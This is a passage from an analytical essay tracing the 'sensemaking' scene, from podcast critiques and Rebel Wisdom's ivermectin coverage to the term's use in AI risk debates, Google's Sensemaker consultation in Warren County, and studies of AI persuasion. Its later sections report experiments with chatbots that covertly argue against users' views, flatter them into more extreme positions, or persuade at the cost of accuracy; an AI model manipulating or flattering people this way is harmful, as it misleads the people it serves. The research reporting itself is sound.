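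The scene's most persistent critics are Christopher Kavanagh, who studies the psychology of religion and ritual, and Matthew Browne, a psychologist. Their podcast, Decoding the Gurus, examines people they call secular gurus. Its episode *Daniel Schmachtenberger, Jamie Wheal & Jordan Hall* (2022) critiques a conversation of two hours and forty minutes in which the three men try to establish what sensemaking is. According to the hosts, Hall thinks nobody can simply be told what it is. The hosts compare defining the word to stapling a jellyfish to a wall. They returned to the subject in *A Sense-Making Odyssey, Part 1* (2025), in which Hall, Jordan Peterson and John Vervaeke discuss topics such as "the ultimate unifying meta-narrative".

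Obscurity matters here because people can't find the mistake in a claim they can't state. But many skills are hard to put into words, and people can be good at a skill they define badly. Kavanagh makes a stronger case in Clearer Thinking's *The seductiveness of secular gurus* (2026), though he is discussing online gurus in general. He argues that they often raise fair complaints about science, such as publication bias, and then act as if those complaints proved their own theories. He says he has never heard them discuss pre-registration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the results. A public register of trials would give readers the counts missing from Schmachtenberger's drug example.

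Kavanagh also doubts the educational value of long podcasts, the format Leong admired. He says people become competent through the dull part of a degree, where they work on data and keep getting things wrong. Listening to clever people for hours can make someone feel like an expert when they aren't. This seems right, and it applies to Kavanagh's podcast too. His general argument is weaker where it depends on how he defines a secular guru. He counts narcissism, conspiracy-mongering and profiteering among the marks of one, so it is unsurprising that he can hardly imagine a good one, and whether Schmachtenberger or Hall fits the description is a separate question.

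Two of the scene's members accepted Decoding the Gurus' standing offer of a reply. In *Guru Right to Reply with Jamie Wheal* (2022), the conversation soon moved from the original video to COVID and the state of academia. The hosts called their earlier coverage "relatively scathing" and praised Wheal for taking it well. They agreed with him on some points, though their worldviews differed considerably. Alexander Beiner, the other founder of Rebel Wisdom, appeared on *Right to Reply* in November 2025, and that conversation also turned to whether academia deserves its authority. Both times, an argument about a word became one about whom to trust, which was probably the underlying disagreement from the start.

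COVID forced the scene to answer that. In the summer of 2021, the biologist Bret Weinstein and his wife Heather Heying were using their DarkHorse podcast to promote ivermectin, an anti-parasite drug, and to warn that the vaccines were dangerous. *Bret Weinstein, Would-Be Galileo*, from McGill University's Office for Science and Society, calls him a conspiracy theorist. Rebel Wisdom had interviewed both of them and counted them as friends.

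Rebel Wisdom began with something like Rule Omega. Its film on ivermectin featured Tess Lawrie, a leading advocate of the drug, and two sceptics, the epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz and the emergency doctor Graham Walker. YouTube removed the film on 4 August as medical misinformation and restored it after an appeal, without explaining either decision. This was clumsy moderation of a film that included both sides. But viewers could not tell who was right just by hearing both sides. A preprint site had just withdrawn one of the largest favourable trials after outside researchers examined its spreadsheet and found what looked like copied patient records.

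David Fuller of Rebel Wisdom then investigated the vaccine claims and published a very critical article in *Areo* magazine on 12 August, alongside a film and a longer review of the evidence. He discussed with the magazine's editor, Iona Italia, what it meant to criticise friends in public. A later Rebel Wisdom film featured Eric Osgood, a doctor who had left the main group promoting ivermectin and was alarmed by how close the group had come to anti-vaccine activists.

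This is the best evidence that people in the scene could catch a serious error among their own friends. It is less clear how much credit the methods deserve. Fuller was an experienced reporter, and his work here was mostly journalism. He checked claims, found critics who knew the subject, worked with an editor and interviewed a disillusioned insider. Mindfulness may have helped him face an unpleasant task. By the following winter, though, Rebel Wisdom's *The Religious Wars of the Pandemic Endgame* was looking for the "hidden religiosity" of both sides, a theme much harder to get wrong, and therefore to correct, than a claim about vaccine deaths.

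Scott Alexander applied rationalist methods to the same dispute in November 2021, going through the ivermectin trials one at a time. He concluded that the drug probably did little against COVID, and suggested that some of the good results came from places where many patients had intestinal worms, which ivermectin kills. The largest trial of its time, by Reis, Silva and colleagues (2022), supported his main conclusion. Of 679 patients given ivermectin, 14.7 per cent went to hospital or needed prolonged emergency care, against 16.3 per cent of the 679 given a placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce.

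Kavanagh mocked Alexander for spending 25,000 words on ivermectin. In *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, Alexander concedes that this may not have been the best use of his time, but rejects the criticism from a man who has devoted his career to the same material. Rationalists and sensemakers both think ordinary people can learn to judge a disputed claim for themselves. Kavanagh thinks that someone without expertise will usually do better to follow the consensus, especially in medicine. On ivermectin, his advice gave the right answer in a few seconds, but it would not have persuaded the people Alexander and Fuller were writing for, who had already stopped trusting the consensus.

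The rationalists have also failed to notice a friend's dishonesty. Sam Bankman-Fried was one of the largest donors to effective altruism until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Many of the people who took his money routinely put numbers on their beliefs, but they still missed the fraud. Professional investors missed it too, but the rationalists had made good judgement the point of their community.

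Fuller at least spoke up while it could still make a difference, and he was criticized for it. McLachlan's *David Fuller* presents him as an unqualified journalist trying to silence research that challenged the official account. Because Rebel Wisdom depended on memberships, its own audience posed a more serious danger. Viewers who had come because they distrusted the mainstream could cancel when Rebel Wisdom sided with it, and hosts who want to keep such viewers learn what not to say. This is audience capture, which is Schmachtenberger's argument about incentives applied to his own hosts. Fuller had discussed audience capture with the writer Meghan Daum, who then invited him onto The Unspeakable to ask whether the unorthodox media were turning into a "homodoxy", with an orthodoxy of their own.

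When Fuller discussed the closure on Other Life, he linked the exhaustion of "heterodoxy" to the passing of peak "wokeness". His argument suggests that the company had lost its opponent as well as some of its allies. The conversation also covered audience capture and the damage COVID had done to public intellectual life.

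## How the word entered discussions of AI

Rebel Wisdom closed about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. "Sensemaking", the word it had helped to popularise, then entered discussions of AI, where people use it for different things. Schmachtenberger warns that AI could make societies worse at understanding their situation. A few writers influenced by him want AI safety researchers to take up his wider theory of global risk. Google uses the word for software that summarises public comments.

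### From recommendation feeds to language models

In 2019 Schmachtenberger's complaints about AI mainly concerned recommendation algorithms. *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023) took on a much larger subject. Nate Hagens, who hosts a podcast about energy and the environment, begins with the older worry that people will no longer know what is true, because anyone will be able to find something online, much of it fake, to support their side. Schmachtenberger spends little time on this and talks mostly about what people will use AI to do.

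He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Organisations mostly pursue goals they can measure, and they can do a lot of damage to whatever those goals leave out. In his example, an agency fighting hunger has to show how many people it has fed in order to keep its budget, so it may support fertilisers that create dead zones in the ocean. AI makes everyone better at reaching goals of this kind. Unlike a nuclear weapon, it helps with drug design, drones, advertising and the chips that run more AI. A program that searches for medicines can also search for poisons.

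Schmachtenberger calls AI an accelerant of the metacrisis, his term for the many global risks that he says share underlying causes and cannot be solved one by one. But he counts an autonomous AI with its own goals as a separate risk.

Some of the support for this is weak. Hagens says energy efficiency has risen 36 per cent since 1990 while energy use has risen 63 per cent, and he attributes this to the Jevons paradox, in which efficiency makes energy cheaper to use and so increases demand. But these figures do not show that efficiency caused the increase, since the world's population grew by about half and average incomes rose over the same period. Schmachtenberger also says Google's chess program played itself a trillion times in three hours, while its developers reported 44 million games in nine hours. His point requires only that the program beat the leading chess engine without studying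 any human games, which it did.

His account of competition is more persuasive. A company that studies the dangers of a product reaches the market later than one that doesn't, so the people who worry least tend to earn the money and pay for the lobbying. He mentions OpenAI and Anthropic, which both began with safety as a central concern and ended up competing to develop AI.

But Schmachtenberger also says that only a group whose goal is "the thriving of all life in perpetuity" could safely build a superintelligence. No group has ever had such a goal, and rivals with narrow goals have still made dangerous technology safer. For example, liability, inspections and shared accident reports made flying much safer while airlines kept pursuing profit. He could answer that airlines learned from crashes, and that the worst AI accident might leave nobody to learn from it. That is a good reason for stricter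 rules, but it does not show that developers need to care about all life.

He hopes for a "third attractor", a way for societies to coordinate that avoids both catastrophe and a central power strong enough to prevent one by force. He thinks AI might help, for instance by combining the views of many people.

The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against technology designed to capture attention, brought Schmachtenberger's ideas to a larger audience by interviewing him on its podcast in 2021. Its early *Humane Design Guide* had already listed sensemaking, along with attention and emotion, among the human sensitivities that designers should protect. In the guide, the word meant how people combine what they sense with what they know, which is closer to its meaning in psychology than in the liminal web.

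### The metacrisis argument addressed to AI safety

Euan McLean, a former particle physicist who has worked in AI safety, put the scene's case to effective altruists in *The Root Cause*, a dialogue from 2025. One character, Diego, is developing an alignment technique, a method for making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, but he no longer believes it will matter. He tells his manager, Amina, that even if it works and Anthropic adopts it, other companies may not, and if the fourth very powerful system lacks the technique, it could still kill everyone. Amina replies that the aligned systems would stop it. Diego doubts that companies racing one another will align even the first few.

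Aligning one system does not end the race between developers. Amina says this is why they have colleagues working on regulation, but Diego thinks politics is too slow. He expects that even if regulation succeeded, later technologies would bring new dangers. "If you roll the dice over and over again, eventually you're going to lose," he says. He traces the race to assumptions that he thinks modern culture rarely questions: that people are naturally rivals, that better technology is always good, and that markets will do what is right. A lasting solution would have to change these assumptions.

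The dice argument is weaker than it sounds. If every decade carries a 10 per cent chance of a final catastrophe, humanity has a 35 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 4 per cent chance of lasting three. But if the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each decade, humanity has an 81 per cent chance of never suffering one. Humanity's odds therefore depend on whether people get better at managing new dangers faster than they create them, and Diego doesn't show that they can't.

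Amina's main objection is that cultural change would take too long. She expects artificial general intelligence within a couple of years, and says that a patient having a heart attack needs a defibrillator, not a low-fat diet. Diego answers that artificial general intelligence may take much longer to arrive, that culture can change quickly, and that AI could speed the change up. His example of fast change is an internet joke, which Amina has never heard of. The example is weak support, because jokes change far more easily than beliefs about markets or human nature. Leong, who had introduced the sensemaking scene to LessWrong, sided with Amina in the comments.

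Diego and Amina also score the metacrisis on the three criteria effective altruists use to compare problems. They give it 10 out of 10 for scale, 9 for neglectedness and 2 for tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would bring. One commenter asked how anyone could score the tractability of a problem they had not yet defined. The same commenter pointed out that countries had cooperated against chemical weapons and ozone-damaging gases, and that campaigns against slavery and for the vote had won by taking one problem at a time. Another doubted that a single remedy would fit so many problems, since a solution that works for five is less likely to exist than five separate ones.

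These replies seem stronger than the argument. When the first commenter questioned whether modernity had caused a mental health crisis, McLean conceded that it was very hard to measure but said "it just feels so true". That feeling may be a reason to investigate the claim, but it shouldn't persuade anyone who feels differently. By the end, Diego himself no longer wants effective altruists to work on the metacrisis as a cause, only to keep it in mind when they choose between causes.

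McLean now runs integral altruism, a network that tries to combine effective altruism with ideas from the liminal web. A commenter on its introductory post, *What is integral altruism?*, complained that people who insist on seeing the whole system have produced useful analysis but very few actions. McLean replied that wide and narrow views suit different situations and that he wants people in the network to be able to use both. He accepted that the network could get stuck generating ideas.

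Jonah Wilberg (2025) made a more careful case in *Metacrisis and AI governance*, a talk he gave to the network that September. He took five of Schmachtenberger's ideas and asked what each would add to research on AI governance. By his account, researchers already knew that the world faces several possible catastrophes, that competition drives many of them (Scott Alexander's Moloch), and that AI stands out among them. He thought they had paid less attention to the other two ideas: that civilisation as a whole is misaligned with human values, and that the world needs a third attractor.

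If civilisation is misaligned, an AI that faithfully serves one person or upholds current institutions could still do great harm. Wilberg wants alignment with people's "real values" and with the biosphere, but this leaves open who decides what those values are. A reader asked in the Second Renaissance forum thread *Metacrisis and AI governance* whether civilisation is a well-defined system, and whether any civilisation in history has been properly aligned. Wilberg changed "civilisation" to "global system" in the written version, which answers only the first question. He also said that he had avoided mentioning Marx or capitalism because he was writing for rationalists.

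The written version, *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, includes Easter Island among the cultures that collapsed after damaging their environment. That example is now doubtful. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) studied the genomes of 15 islanders and found no sign of a population collapse in the 1600s, when it supposedly happened.

Wilberg thinks AI governance concentrates on preventing a disastrous race and should give equal attention to the risk that a government or company uses AI to seize control. This is his most useful point, and one can accept it without believing that all global risks have a common root. His remedy includes "improved collective sense-making". He clearly takes the term from the liminal web, which he names as the home of metacrisis research.

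### Google's Sensemaker in Bowling Green

Jigsaw, Google's technology incubator, describes sensemaking as an "emerging field" and publishes free software for it. The software uses a language model to propose topics from a collection of short public comments, unless the organisers have supplied their own. The model then sorts each comment into one or more topics, so a request for a bus to a new museum might go under both transport and culture. Finally, it uses the comments and people's votes on them to summarise each topic and where people agreed and disagreed.

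The votes can come from Polis, an open-source website where people submit short statements and mark other people's with agree, disagree or pass. Participants cannot reply to one another, which prevents quarrels but also stops anyone from explaining an objection. Polis groups people who vote alike, and can then look for statements that every group supports. As Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues described in 2021, it estimates, for each group, the chance that a member agrees with a statement, then multiplies the estimates. Each estimate is the number of people in the group who agreed plus one, divided by the number who voted plus two, which keeps a handful of votes from counting too heavily.

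For example, suppose that 100 people in one group and 20 in another vote on two proposals. The first wins 90 votes in the large group and 10 in the small one, and the second wins 70 and 14. The first is more popular overall, with 83 per cent support compared with 70 per cent for the second. But it scores 91/102 × 11/22, or about 0.45, while the second scores 71/102 × 15/22, or about 0.47. Polis ranks the second higher because only half the smaller group supports the first.

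Warren County, Kentucky, tried the combination in early 2025. StateScoop reported that the area around Bowling Green, the county's main city, had 150,000 people and expected another 75,000 by 2050. According to PBS, the county's head, Doug Gorman, had gathered about 100 community leaders to plan for this growth when Jigsaw approached him. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* explains that anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county could answer one open question about its future.

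The public report, *We Asked. You answered*, says 7,890 residents responded 1,034,868 times over 33 days. They submitted 3,940 ideas, according to Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*. That works out to about 131 responses per person and 263 per idea, so the average idea got a response from only about 3 per cent of participants, which is still plenty for judging its popularity among them. Participants asked for better roads, more paths for walking and cycling, new arts venues and possibly a rail service.

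Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* says that about 10 per cent of Bowling Green's residents took part, but this compares participants from the whole county with the city's population. The participants were about 5 per cent of the county's population, which StateScoop puts at 150,000. Even that is impressive, since Gorman said that an ordinary meeting on these subjects attracts 23 people.

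The quality of the results is harder to judge. Google Cloud claims in *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* that the software saved 28 days of work and that 83 per cent of residents surveyed expected the report to lead to a better plan. But Google is advertising its own product, and residents' expectations don't show that the plan improved. A better check would be to have several people sort and summarise a sample of the comments by hand, then see what the software had missed.

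Participants had also volunteered, so they may have differed from their neighbours. A national follow-up, We the People, addressed this by recruiting a total of about 2,500 Americans from all congressional districts. In PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*, the pollster Scott Rasmussen says the organisers chose participants at random and made the sample representative by age, race, party and education.

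Jigsaw's use of the word is closest to its use in information science. Russell and his colleagues at PARC described much the same task in 1993, so the field is not really new. There is no evidence that Jigsaw took the word from the liminal web, though Schmachtenberger shares Jigsaw's aim of showing a divided public what it agrees on.

### AI for epistemics

Rationalists and effective altruists have a parallel project, but they rarely use the word "sensemaking" for it. They call it "AI for epistemics", where "epistemics" means the quality of the processes by which people form beliefs. Lukas Finnveden used the phrase in the title of a 2024 essay, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published *AI Tools for Existential Security* in 2025. In it, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose speeding up work on AI that helps people forecast,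 reason and negotiate. The Future of Life Foundation, which helps start new organisations, ran a fellowship on AI for human reasoning that year. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* lists "AI persuasion and epistemic disruption" among the areas the movement has neglected.

In 2026 Forethought published sketches of tools that would improve public epistemics, or how well a society finds out, shares and acts on what is true. One would attach context to misleading posts anywhere on the internet. Another would show how often a speaker's past claims had proved right, and a third would highlight language that pushes readers towards a conclusion without giving a reason. The first and third tools address messages that are accurate but unrepresentative.

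These tools have the problem that Schmachtenberger described in 2019. A company can measure within minutes whether a chatbot has changed someone's mind, but it may take years to find out whether a forecast was right. Companies will therefore find it easier to train AI to persuade than to inform, unless their customers can tell the difference.

### Three claims that evidence can test

The claim that "AI is degrading our sensemaking" is too vague to test, but it contains at least three narrower claims that researchers can test. AI may lead people to believe more falsehoods, divide them further, or make them more likely to trust unreliable sources or doubt reliable ones.

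AI can change people's minds. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Neither result shows that people ended up with false beliefs, since good arguments also persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported a more worrying result in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). In their experiment with almost 77,000 people in Britain, the techniques that made language models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

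The same ability can correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had about 2,200 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. So whether AI makes people more or less accurate will depend largely on what its operators ask it to argue.

Many people fear hidden influence most, but the evidence on it is fairly reassuring. In *Eight Weeks of Stealth AI Persuasion Has Little Effect on Political Views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. A one-point shift could still decide a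 close election if every chatbot pushed the same way, but the chatbot in this experiment argued against whatever each user believed, which would bring the two sides slightly closer together.

In experiments, a chatbot's effect on political division depends on how it behaves. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that short conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. People preferred the flattering chatbot, so companies have a commercial reason to supply it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator that wrote statements a group could agree on. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and were less divided after the discussion. These experiments don't show whether the chatbots people actually use have made any country more divided.

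There is some direct evidence that AI can reduce trust even when that trust is warranted. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines, some labelled as AI-generated, to nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States. The label made people less willing to believe a headline, whether it was true or false and whether AI or a person had written it. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested a related danger, that politicians will dismiss real scandals as fake. Doing so won politicians back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. Those experiments used older videos, and people may doubt video more now that AI can produce convincing fakes.

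Persuasion studies assign conversations at random, so they can show that a conversation changed someone's mind. They provide much less evidence about collective understanding, because outside an experiment people choose whom to listen to, hear from the other side and talk to their friends. A society's knowledge also depends on whether people make different mistakes, which a study of separate individuals cannot measure.

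If 101 people vote on a factual question, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all instead follow the advice of the same AI, which is right 80 per cent of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time. The actual loss would be smaller, because real voters are never fully independent. A study that tested these people one at a time would find the individual improvement but miss the decline in the majority's accuracy.
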